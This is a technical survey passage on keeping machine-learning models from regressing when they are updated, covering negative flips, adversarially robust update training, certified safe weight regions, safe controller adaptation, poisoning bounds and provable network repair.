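In security, a negative flip can let a known threat back in. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated malware detectors on successive three-month batches of apps, using several methods designed to prevent forgetting. Average performance on earlier apps stayed high, but up to 3–6% of malware went from detected to undetected after an update. With one of these methods, 3.40% of malware flipped but only 0.49% of harmless apps did. Since harmless apps greatly outnumber malware,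 a single rate over all apps would have been close to 0.49%. Language models show the same pattern. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) found that 7–13% of answers outside an update's intended scope switched between right and wrong, while net accuracy barely changed. The section "What can be guaranteed when a language model is fine-tuned" covers such regressions.

It is hard to predict which cases will flip. The models tend to be uncertain about them, but Yan and colleagues found that uncertainty did not clearly separate these cases from others. A maker therefore can't just test the cases that were difficult for the old version.

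### Flips under attack

An update can also weaken a model against an attacker without changing its answer on any ordinary input. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call this a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. Let B(x) be the set of all inputs an attacker could make by altering the input x, within a set limit on the size of the change. A robustness negative flip occurs when the old model gets every input in B(x) right and the new model gets at least one wrong.

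Suppose a malware filter gives each file two scores, a and b, and an attacker can change each by at most 1. The old filter flags a file if a > 3, and the new one flags it if a + b > 8.5. The new filter catches a malicious file with scores (2, 9), which the old one missed, and still catches it after any permitted change, because the sum can't fall below 9. But an attacker can now get a malicious file with scores (5, 5) past the filter by lowering both scores to 4, which brings the sum down to 8. The old filter would still have flagged that file, because a can't fall below 4. Both filters flag the unaltered file, so comparing them only on unaltered files would not reveal the problem.

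This example also shows why testers have to search for attacks again for each version. The best attack on the old filter lowers only a, giving (4, 5). The new filter flags that file because its sum is 9, so a tester who only replayed old attacks would conclude that the file was still safe.

An update can improve average security but weaken it for particular inputs. Training against attacks moves the boundary between right and wrong answers to reduce the average loss, which leaves some inputs further from the boundary and others closer to it. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, and one who can query both versions can look for inputs that have become vulnerable.

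Angioni and colleagues measured the effect on seven published networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attack program AutoPGD used 50 steps to search for a harmful alteration that changed no colour value by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Replacing a network with a more robust one caused robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of 2,000 test photographs.

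In one such replacement, the share of photographs that withstood the attack rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18. Although 144 photographs became safe, 126 that had been safe became vulnerable, a robustness negative flip rate of 6.30%.

These counts depend on the attack program. If it misses a successful attack on the old version, the count may include an input that was never safe. If it misses one on the new version, the count omits a real flip. A complete verifier would settle each case but would need much more computation.

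### Training the new version to keep right answers

Copying all the old model's outputs would prevent negative flips but also preserve its errors. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues proposed, mainly copies the outputs that were right. If z(x) and z'(x) are the lists of class scores from the old and new versions, training minimises

ordinary loss + λ · Σᵢ (α + β · cᵢ) · ½‖z'(xᵢ) − z(xᵢ)‖²,

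where cᵢ is 1 if the old version was right on case i and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the settings that worked best, the new version is drawn towards the old scores six times as strongly on cases the old version got right.

When the team retrained the same 18-layer network on ImageNet, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. For an update from an 18-layer to a 50-layer network, a variant of the method cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.90%, and the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.32%. In the first experiment, copying only the right answers (α = 0, β = 1) reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.25%, and setting β to 20 gave 6.94%, higher than the 6.44% without the method.

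Averaging the outputs of many networks reduces the part of the problem caused by chance. With 16 networks in both the old and the new version, the rate fell to 1.70%. But the new version had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, too many for most devices.

Positive-congruent training helps less when an update adds classes. In the experiment by Ricci and colleagues, it reduced the rate only from 9.15% to between 7.55% and 8.09%. Their own method adds a constant to the new classes' scores during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to learn wider gaps between the old and new classes. The method also copies correct answers from both the old model and a separate model trained on all the classes. It lowered the rate to 6.09% with almost no change in the overall error rate. When they fine-tuned the last layer of a vision transformer, a more modern network, on a smaller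 dataset, the rate fell from 7.08% to 3.26%.

A lower flip rate doesn't always mean a safer model. Ghiani and colleagues applied positive-congruent training to a detector that reads an app's instructions with a convolutional network. The share of malware that flipped fell from 7.08% to 3.35%, but the share detected also fell, from 76% to 64%. A detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose at the next update, so makers should report the flip rate together with the detection rate.

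Positive-congruent training can also destroy a model's resistance to attack, because it uses only unaltered inputs. Robustness-congruent adversarial training, the method of Angioni and colleagues, applies the same idea to attacked inputs. It starts from a new model that is already more robust than the old one, called the source model. At each step an attack program looks for the alteration x' of a training photograph that most increases

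γ · (loss on x') + α · (distance from the source model's scores on x') + β · c · (distance from the old model's scores on x'),

where c is 1 if the old model is right on x' and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this sum. The term with α preserves the source model's general robustness, and the term with β preserves the old model's answers where it withstood the attack.

They tested this on ten updates in which the new model was better on both ordinary and attacked photographs. The table gives averages over the ten, in per cent. The third row shows a simpler method that adds attacks to positive-congruent training without using a source model.

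| Method | Error rate | Negative flips | Error rate under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement without further training | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| Positive-congruent training with attacks | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

Unlike the other two training methods, robustness-congruent adversarial training clearly reduced ordinary negative flips without losing much robustness. But it hardly reduced robustness negative flips. Their average rate fell by 0.18 percentage points, or about four photographs in 2,000, and the rate rose in three of the ten updates. The method is useful mainly for avoiding the damage that positive-congruent training does.

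### Why consistency does not certify an update

Angioni and colleagues also prove that training with a limit on regressions is statistically consistent, meaning that it approaches the best permitted model as the amount of data grows. The proof considers a learner that picks the model with the lowest training loss among those whose loss on the cases the old model got right stays below a small limit. With high probability, the chosen model satisfies

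true loss on cases the old model got right ≤ ε + 2B(n₀),

where ε is the regression that the maker tolerates, n₀ is the number of training cases the old model got right, and B(n₀) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₀. The result covers attacked inputs too, if the loss counts an input as wrong whenever some permitted alteration succeeds.

This is a good reason to expect the method to improve with more data, but it can't certify a particular update. The theorem doesn't give a value of B for a real network. If B were 5 percentage points with 10,000 cases, the formula would allow regressions 10 points above ε, and reducing that to 1 point would take a million cases. The theorem also describes the exact solution of the training problem, and nobody can tell how close the experiments came to it with 12 passes through the data and a fast one-step attack. The proof assumes that the old model is independent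 of the training data, but the published networks had learned from the same photographs. Angioni and colleagues say a more complicated proof could remove this assumption. Even with unlimited data, the theorem limits only an average, so it doesn't protect any individual case.

A certificate has to apply to the parameters that the maker will release. One method uses the gap between the old model's highest and second-highest scores. Usama and Qadir prove that if an update moves every score by at most δ, it can change the answer only where this gap was 2δ or less. With scores of 5.0 and 4.2 and δ = 0.3, the gap of 0.8 exceeds 2δ = 0.6, so the answer stays the same. The difficulty is proving that a value of δ holds for a whole set of inputs, which the section "Re-verifying the updated model by reusing the earlier proof" covers.

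### Designing the comparison

Without such a proof, a maker has to rely on testing both versions on fresh cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that only cases on which the versions disagree can be regressions, so experts only have to label those. In the example with 10,000 cases, that is at most 1,400, because the versions agree on the 8,600 that both get right and perhaps on some that both get wrong.

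The maker should also compare the old version with itself, because computers may round numbers differently when they process inputs in different groups. Usama and Qadir measure how many answers this changes before attributing any changes to an update.

A missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but the negative flip rate counts them equally. Suppose the 400 negative flips in the example consist of 40 newly missed tumours and 360 new false alarms, and the 600 positive flips consist of 20 newly found tumours and 580 avoided false alarms. If a missed tumour counts as much as 50 false alarms, the new errors add 40 × 50 + 360 = 2,360 units of harm and the corrections remove 20 × 50 + 580 = 1,580. The update therefore does more harm than good, even though it raises accuracy by 2 points. The maker should set the weights before seeing the results, since different weights could reverse the conclusion.

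**Subgroups.** The flips may be concentrated in one hospital, age group or type of scanner, so the maker should count them separately for groups chosen in advance. Small groups need particular care because a test may miss harm for lack of data. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update with 32 groups of 512 cases each, in which one group's loss was slightly larger than the maker would accept. A rule that blocked the update only if a test detected significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required positive evidence of acceptable performance in every group released it in 2.6%. Neither rule protects groups that the maker did not define.

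**Past failures.** Every failure found in use should go into a permanent test set that each later version must pass. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also checks whether the classifier gives the same answer when an input is altered in ways that shouldn't change the answer. In one test, a retrained version was more accurate overall but failed this check more often. When a failure comes from an attack, the maker should store the original input and the limit on the size of the alteration, as well as the alteration that succeeded, so that testers can search for successful alterations against each new version.

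Passing these stored tests shows only that the new version handles those cases. Engineers know the cases and often train on them, so the maker needs fresh ones to estimate how often regressions will occur in use.

Even a perfect result on such cases leaves some uncertainty. If the true negative flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

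p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test of 3,000 cases shows no regressions, the true regression rate could therefore still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 regressions in a million uses. Hoeffding's inequality would give a much looser limit of 2.2% for the same cases, because it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the maker would need about 30,000 cases without a regression. The limit for a subgroup depends only on the number of cases from that subgroup. If only 60 of the 3,000 patients are children and none of them shows a regression, the rate among children could still be 4.9%.

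## Computing in advance which updates are safe

A test on fresh cases applies to only one version of a model, so the next update needs another test. A maker can avoid retesting by calculating in advance how far the parameters can move without breaking the requirement. Any later update within those limits meets the requirement without a new test. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such limits with interval bound propagation and keep updates within them.

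### Safe regions

Their definition of safety applies to the procedure that produces updates. Let M be a procedure that takes the present parameters θ and a new data set D′ and returns a change to the parameters. M is safe if

for every D′, E_P[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

This requirement limits the average loss φ on the old model's population P. If φ counts errors, δ = 0.05 keeps the error rate on that population at or below 5%, even if an attacker chose the new data. D′ may also be empty, so the old model must meet the requirement too.

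Nobody can try every data set, but the data affect the model only through its parameters. It is therefore enough to find a safe region (the paper's term is "locally invariant domain"). This is a connected set T of parameter values that contains θ and satisfies

for every θ′ in T, E_P[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

A procedure that always ends inside T is safe. The set containing only θ is a safe region, but it allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest safe region, because the best result available on a new task can only improve as the region grows.

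The largest region usually has a complicated shape. For the two-weight network, the output at x = 1 is at least 1.5 exactly when w₁ is positive and w₁w₂ ≥ 1.5, so the region has a curved edge. Computing the exact shape is infeasible with thousands or millions of weights, so methods search only among simple shapes, mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit.

### Searching for a large box

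In the two-weight network, suppose each weight may move by at most r from its present value in (1, 2). The smallest output at x = 1 occurs when both weights are at their lower limits, so the requirement is

(1 − r)(2 − r) ≥ 1.5.

The largest r that satisfies this is (3 − √7)/2, or about 0.177. Every pair with w₁ in [0.823, 1.177] and w₂ in [1.823, 2.177] is safe.

A real network has no such formula, and its requirement concerns an average over many cases. For each case, interval bound propagation gives the worst score that any weights in the box could produce. In a classifier, this means taking the lower limit of the right class's score and the upper limits of all the others. The search then solves

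maximise size(T) subject to (1/N) · Σᵢ (worst score on case i over T) ≤ δ.

Computing the worst scores takes at most about four times as much work as running the network normally. The average is cautious because it can include more errors than any single set of weights in the box makes. For example, if one set misreads only scan A and another misreads only scan B, each makes one error, but the average includes both errors.

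To handle the constraint, the search puts a price λ ≥ 0 on breaking it and works with the Lagrangian

L = size(T) + λ · (δ − average worst score).

The method alternates between two steps. One raises λ if the average worst score is above δ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average is below δ. The other shifts the limits of the box in the direction that increases L.

In the two-weight network, with log r as the measure of size, L = log r + λ((1 − r)(2 − r) − 1.5). At r = 0.1 the smallest output is 1.71, above the required 1.5, so the box can grow. At r = 0.2 it is 1.44, which is too low, so λ rises until shrinking the box increases L. With small enough steps, r settles at 0.177 and λ at about 2.13, where the gain in log r from a slightly larger box equals the decrease in the λ term.

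These steps need a quantity that changes smoothly. Accuracy does not, so the search uses the probability that the network gives to the right class. The search may also stop slightly too late. A box with r = 0.18 looks almost the same as the correct one but allows an output of 1.492. The program therefore ends by certifying the box. It holds the box fixed, recomputes the worst case with the true accuracy, and rejects the box if it fails. A poor search can still produce a small box, but this check rules out an unsound one.

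The largest box is not always the most useful. If "size" meant the sum of the two widths, the best box around (1, 2) would hold w₁ fixed at 1 and let w₂ range from 1.5 to 2.5, which doesn't help an update that needs to change w₁. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw something similar in a real search, where the box was still growing after 1,000 steps but boxes from early in the search gave the best results on the next task. The later boxes appeared to have grown along weights that hardly mattered, while the weights that mattered most stayed nearly fixed. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each of them. When an update arrives, it uses the box nearest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest loss on the new data.

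### Projecting updates and combining regions

Suppose training would change the weights to (0.7, 2.0). The output at x = 1 would then be 1.4, which breaks the requirement. Projection moves each weight that is outside its limits to the nearest limit. This gives (0.823, 2.0) and an output of about 1.65.

The weights (0.7, 2.5) would give 1.75, so that update was already safe. But it lies outside the box, so projection changes it to (0.823, 2.177). A box excludes many safe updates like this one because of its simple shape.

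Projecting after every training step can work better than projecting only the finished update. The repair in the first section raised w₂ to 2.2 so that the output at x = 1 would be 2.2. That value of w₂ is just outside the box, and projecting the finished update gives an output of only 2.177. Projecting after every step allows training to compensate by adjusting the other weight. The weights (1.1, 2.0), for example, lie inside the box and give exactly 2.2. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project during training in their image experiments, and the same projection can be added to any other method of producing updates.

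When a model learns several tasks in turn, each task needs its own safe region, and later updates must stay in the intersection of these regions. Suppose the two-weight network has moved to (0.85, 2.1), and its output at x = 2 must now be at most 4. The largest safe box with equal half-widths around the new weights has a half-width of about 0.071, which gives w₁ in [0.779, 0.921] and w₂ in [2.029, 2.171]. In the first box, w₁ is at least 0.823, so the intersection has w₁ in [0.823, 0.921] and about a ninth of the first box's area.

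The intersection can only shrink, and it may exclude weights that meet every requirement. Suppose a third task requires an output of at most 1.6 at x = 1. The weights (0.8, 1.95) meet all three requirements, with outputs of 1.56 at x = 1 and 3.12 at x = 2. But the smallest output at x = 1 for any weights in the intersection is 1.67, so no update inside it can meet the third requirement. The algorithm stops if the intersection is empty.

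A maker who has kept some old cases can do better by searching for a new box around the current weights that meets all the requirements at once. The model is then no longer confined by the limits that earlier searches happened to produce.

### One certificate for every later update

The search measures average error on a sample, but the safety requirement applies to the whole population. Hoeffding's bound limits how far the sample average is likely to fall below the population average. With 10,000 fresh cases and 99% confidence, the average worst error over the box must be at most about 3.5% on the sample to guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in the population.

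A single use of the bound covers every model in the box. On each case, the worst error that any model in the box makes is either 0 or 1, so the average of these worst errors limits the error rate of every model in the box. The maker can release any number of updates from the box, and even train them on the certification cases, without weakening the guarantee, which a test of one finished version would not allow.

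The argument fails if the maker chose the box using the same cases. A search that adjusts thousands of limits can fit them to chance features of the sample, making the worst error lower on those cases than on others. Keeping the cases out of the model's training, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require, does not prevent this if the search then uses them. The maker needs one sample to choose the box and another to certify it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) states this condition for a related method, requiring the region to be final before anyone looks at the validation cases.

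Saving several boxes raises the allowance slightly. If the maker certifies 20 of them on the same 10,000 cases and wants 99% confidence in all 20 certificates, the allowance rises from 1.5 to about 1.95 percentage points. Using a small sample raises it much more. In the experiments with stored data, the program drew 200 cases from each earlier task to compute a new box. With 200 cases, even fresh ones, the allowance at 99% confidence is 10.7 points.

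### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they split into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two small convolutional layers and a final layer. In the easiest version, the network receives each image along with the pair of digits it could be, and all the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well. In a harder version, the network has to classify each digit as odd or even, although each task brings new digits. In the hardest, it has to identify the digit from among all those seen so far. Average accuracy fell in both harder versions as tasks accumulated, but the new method remained competitive with elastic weight consolidation and other methods that give no guarantee.

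The CIFAR-10 experiment used an 18-layer network trained on the first pair of classes. Later updates changed only the small classifier at its end. The new method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at distinguishing animals from vehicles. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods actually reached, as expected of a worst-case limit. Identifying the exact class among all those seen so far remained very difficult for every method.

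The largest models in the study were language models, but the updates didn't change them. A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the embeddings of several commercial and open models fixed and trained one linear layer on top to recognise hate speech. They computed a safe region that preserved accuracy on a first data set, then updated the layer for each of five others. The updates sometimes lost a little accuracy on the new data, but the guaranteed accuracy on the original data was high enough to be useful. They got similar results when they updated a classifier of English reviews for other languages.

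A single linear layer is the best case for interval arithmetic, because each weight appears only once and the limits on the scores for any one text are therefore exact. The boxes still have to be narrow when there are many weights. For example, if an embedding has 1,024 entries of size 1/32 and every weight may move by up to 0.01, a class's score can move by up to 1,024 × 0.01/32 = 0.32, and the gap between two classes by up to 0.64.

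Knowing something about the next task makes the boxes much more useful. In the hardest MNIST test, the network averaged only 20% accuracy on the second task within the boxes found by a plain search. The team then used a small sample of the second task to estimate which weights it would need, froze the other 82.5%, and searched for a box in the remaining weights. Accuracy rose to 73%, though with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points across runs. Freezing 95% of the weights brought it down to 7% or less. Without the sample, the best average was 39%. A misleading sample would make the box less useful but not less safe, because the certificate doesn't depend on the sample.

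The extra computation was modest for this small network. Learning two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for plain training. Searching for the region took 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

### InterContiNet, the forerunner

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of keeping weights in certified boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, starts with a wide box around the trained weights and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy inside it reaches a chosen share of the model's actual accuracy. The box for each new task has to fit inside the previous one. In one experiment, the model scored 95.3% on the first task, and a share of 95% guaranteed an accuracy of about 90.5% on that task for the rest of training.

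InterContiNet reached 98.93% accuracy on the split MNIST digits when it was given the task, slightly above the 97.01% of elastic weight consolidation. When it had to choose among all ten digits, it reached 40.73%, compared with 18.90% for elastic weight consolidation and 98.49% for a network trained on all the digits together. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 test it reached 19.07%, compared with 82.72% for a network trained on all the classes together. Avoiding uncontrolled forgetting therefore did not make the network good at the new tasks.

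Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the training cases, so it doesn't establish an error rate for the population. They also had to exclude batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs using running averages, because they could not predict how those averages would change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error and replace the shrinking with a search for a large box. In their experiments, InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed until they allowed hardly any update. It was also very sensitive to its settings, with published learning rates ranging from 10³ down to 10⁻²⁰. On the two MNIST tasks it took 70 seconds, including 52 to compute the region.

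### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers average performance on the old population. If a hospital replaces its scanner, an updated model can keep its error rate below 5% on the old scanner's images and still be wrong on 40% of the new ones. The maker has to test the model on the new images separately.

Because the guarantee limits an average, it also permits negative flips on the old population. A maker who wants to protect particular cases has to extend the requirement so that every model in the box must get those cases right.

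Depth is the main technical obstacle. In the ten-layer chain from the first section, each weight can fall by only 1.05% if the output is to fall by no more than 10%. Interval arithmetic makes the problem worse for the early layers, because each later layer can make the intervals looser. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of deep networks to end up practically frozen. An update can then change how the network uses its existing features, but it can hardly add new ones. That may be enough to adapt a hate-speech filter to a new website, but not to train a car's camera system to recognise an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

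Some necessary patches require weights outside the box. The largest output that the first box allows at x = 1 is 1.177 × 2.177, or about 2.56. If fixing a newly found fault requires an output of 3 there, no weights in the box can produce it, even though that output would satisfy the old requirement by a wide margin. The maker can search for a differently shaped box that contains the patch, or make the repair first and then verify the repaired model.

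In whole language models, it is also hard to find the parameters that matter to safety. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that the regions identified from different data sets overlap poorly. The section "What can be guaranteed when a language model is fine-tuned" covers these models.

### Controllers and forbidden actions

Unlike a classifier's outputs, a controller's actions determine which states it meets next, so an update changes the states on which the maker would measure its errors. SafeAdapt (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) requires the controller to choose a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists, so the method does not rely on average error.

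Engineers first supply a rule that labels an action unsafe in a state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A program uses the rule to list all the states with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each. The next step is to search for a box around the current weights such that any weights inside it make the controller pick a safe action in every listed state. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a certified Rashomon set, after the term for a collection of different models that all perform well.

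The controller gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. This choice can switch abruptly as the weights change, so the search uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If no state has more than M safe actions, it is enough for this total to exceed

M / (1 + M)

in every listed state. With two safe actions, for example, the total has to exceed 2/3. The more probable of the two then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the controller takes a safe action. Below the threshold this can fail. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the controller takes the unsafe action.

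Interval bound propagation gives the lowest total that any weights in the box can produce in each state. If that total exceeds the threshold in every listed state, every controller in the box is safe in all of those states. This certificate needs no confidence level because it covers the full list rather than a sample. During later training, the program clips the weights to the box after each step.

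The proof assumes that the list of states is finite and complete, that each state on it has at least one safe action, and that the old controller already passes the threshold. It also assumes that the controller always takes its most probable action. If the controller instead sampled actions from its probabilities, it could pass the test in a state with two safe actions and still take an unsafe one there almost a third of the time.

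Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds. In one, Frozen Lake, a controller has to cross the ice to a goal while avoiding holes. They trained it on one layout, updated it for another with the holes in different places, then retested it on the first. The table gives averages over repeated runs, in per cent.

| Grid and method | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe journeys, old layout | Success, new layout |
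|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, unrestricted training | 88 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 × 4, elastic weight consolidation | 94 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 × 8, unrestricted training | 49 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 × 8, elastic weight consolidation | 79 | 12 | 100 |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 | 88 |

On the smaller grid, unrestricted training left the controller safe in 88% of the critical states, but its path usually passed through one where it was unsafe. Elastic weight consolidation reduced this loss of safety but did not prevent it. SafeAdapt kept every journey safe, but this meant the controller sometimes failed to reach the new goal on the larger grid.

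The other test, Poisoned Apple, has a controller collect good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoid poisoned ones. After unrestricted training, the controller chose safely in only 93% of the critical states, yet all its journeys on the old layout were safe, so checking the journeys alone would have missed the unsafe choices. SafeAdapt again achieved 100% on both measures and matched the best result on the new layout. Its reward on the old layout still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, about the same as after unrestricted training. This could happen without any loss of safety because a controller can avoid every poisoned apple without collecting the good ones.

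The labels describe the old layout, so if the holes have moved permanently, the guarantee does not cover the new one, and an action labelled "safe" may now lead into a hole. The old labels can also hinder the update by ruling out a route that has become safe. In Frozen Lake the controller receives the layout's number as an input, so it can treat the two layouts differently, but a robot whose surroundings have changed may get no such signal. The engineers would then have to write new labels and compute a new region. If the current controller is unsafe under the new labels, no region exists around it, and they have to repair it first.

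These problems are tiny compared with those in practical control. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 or 256 units, and the largest grid had 64 squares. A lorry's speed and position vary continuously, so nobody can list all its states. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

### When the training data may be wrong

Safe regions hold for any training data. A related calculation determines where the weights from a particular training run could have ended up if some of its data had been different. This is useful when a maker suspects an attacker has altered a few cases, or when patients may later ask for their records to be removed.

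*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on every weight after each training step, and these limits hold even if up to n cases are changed. Suppose a step averages the gradients of ten cases, each limited to between −1 and 1. Replacing one case can change the average by at most 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it can change the weight by at most 0.02. The limits widen at the next step because the starting weight is now uncertain too. The final limits form a box that contains every model the run could have produced. If this box lies inside a safe region, no permitted change to the data can break the requirement, and projection is unnecessary.

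The limits assume that the initial weights, the order of the cases and the training settings stay the same. They also become loose quickly. For a ten-parameter model with 128 training cases, one of which might have the wrong label, interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7. An exact optimisation reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. For small linear models, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact worst effect of an attack by treating all of training and testing as one optimisation problem.

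Interval limits can still be useful for a small classifier on top of a large model. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker applied them to classifiers that used embeddings from Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models, to bound the expected difference between a classifier's training loss and its loss on the population. Here too, the bounds became looser with more layers and longer training.

### Choosing this method

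Computing a region is worthwhile when a maker expects many small updates to a small network, or to the last layer of a large one, and the old requirement will still apply. It is especially useful when the maker will lose access to the old data or cannot see the new data. For example, a company could supply hospitals with a classifier and a list of limits, let each hospital train the classifier on its own patient data, and check the result by comparing each weight with its two limits. Patient data would not have to leave the hospital, but each hospital would still need to test the classifier on its own patients.

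For a single planned update, verifying the finished version is usually better than computing a safe region. It is easier than verifying every version in a box, because the weights are known and the interval limits are tighter. Direct verification is also usually better for an urgent patch that requires a large change, since the patch may fall outside the region and the time spent computing the region would be wasted.

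## Repairing a newly found failure with a guarantee

When someone finds a vulnerability, the developer usually has a few inputs on which the model fails and knows the correct outputs. Retraining with these inputs added to the training data reduces only the average error, which can be low even if the model still gets a particular input wrong. Retraining therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be correct on these inputs or similar ones, or that it will remain correct on inputs it already handled correctly.

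In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) fine-tuned a small network from the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark to remove violations of a safety rule. Errors on the points sampled for training rose from 3 to 181. The fine-tuned network also got 650 points wrong out of 5,466 others that the original had got right.

In provable repair, the developer writes the required outputs as constraints and solves for model parameters that satisfy them. After ordinary retraining, the developer can prove that the listed failures are fixed by running the model on each one, but can't test every input in a region that contains infinitely many. If retraining fails, the developer also can't tell whether the task is impossible or the training settings were poor.

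### The smallest repair of an alarm

Consider an alarm that receives two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and sounds when w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least 0. Its weights are w = (1, −1). It misses a danger at (1, 2), where the sum is −1. If a and b are the changes to the two weights, the alarm will sound there when

(1 + a) + 2(−1 + b) ≥ 0, which simplifies to a + 2b ≥ 1.

If neither weight changes by more than c, then a + 2b is at most 3c, so c must be at least 1/3. The smallest repair therefore adds 1/3 to each weight. The new weights (4/3, −2/3) give a sum of 0 at (1, 2), so the alarm sounds.

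Unfortunately, it now also sounds at (1, 1.5), which is harmless. The sum there has risen from −0.5 to 1/3. Keeping the alarm silent at this point requires a second constraint:

a + 1.5b < 0.5.

Subtracting this from the first constraint gives 0.5b > 0.5, so b must exceed 1, and a must then be below −1. For example, a = −1.035 and b = 1.02 satisfy both constraints. Protecting both inputs therefore requires changing each weight by just over 1, three times as much as in the original repair.

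These changes ruin the alarm elsewhere. At (2, 1) the old sum was 1 and the alarm sounded, but the new sum is −0.05. If (2, 1) is also a danger, no repair exists, because

(1, 1.5) = 2/3 · (1, 2) + 1/6 · (2, 1).

Any weights that give both dangers a sum of at least 0 also give the harmless input a sum of at least 0. A linear constraint solver detects such contradictions, whereas training would keep failing.

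A repair also needs a margin. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that repair tools typically search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding (4/3, −2/3) to (1.33, −0.67) lowers the sum at (1, 2) from 0 to −0.01, and the alarm is silent again. Requiring a sum of at least 0.1 would have prevented this.

### Repairing one layer of a network

The same calculation works for a linear last layer. The earlier layers turn each failing input into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the class scores are linear in the last layer's weights. For the model to choose the right class, that class's score must exceed each of the others, which gives one constraint for each wrong class.

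Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing a weight can switch a ReLU on or off, and the output then stops changing in proportion to the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, avoids this by using two copies of the network. One copy stays unchanged and determines which ReLUs are on. The other follows those settings, whatever its own values are, and produces the output. The repair proceeds as follows:

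1. Choose a layer of the second copy.
2. For each listed input x, compute the output f(x) and a table J(x) showing how much the output moves when each weight in the layer changes.
3. Write the wanted outputs as linear constraints on f(x) + J(x)Δ, where Δ is the list of weight changes. This expression is exact because Δ cannot switch any ReLU.
4. Use a linear-programming solver to find the smallest Δ that satisfies all the constraints. If there is none, try another layer.

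The drawback is that the maker has to deploy both copies. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, APRNN, that needs only one. It can change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. It also adds constraints that keep each ReLU on a chosen side of zero for the listed inputs, and these may exclude a repair that would have worked.

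### From single inputs to regions

Suppose the alarm must sound whenever x₁ = 1 and x₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The sum is linear in x, so its lowest value on this segment is at one of the ends. Two constraints therefore cover infinitely many inputs:

a + 1.8b ≥ 0.8 and a + 2.2b ≥ 1.2.

Adding 0.375 to each weight satisfies both.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so PRDNN finds all the linear pieces within the region and applies the constraints at their corners. The unchanged copy keeps the pieces fixed during the repair. Finding the pieces is practical only for regions with one or two dimensions. On the aircraft network, which has five inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices in 21 seconds. All 5,466 sampled points that had been correct stayed correct, and the repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the slices.

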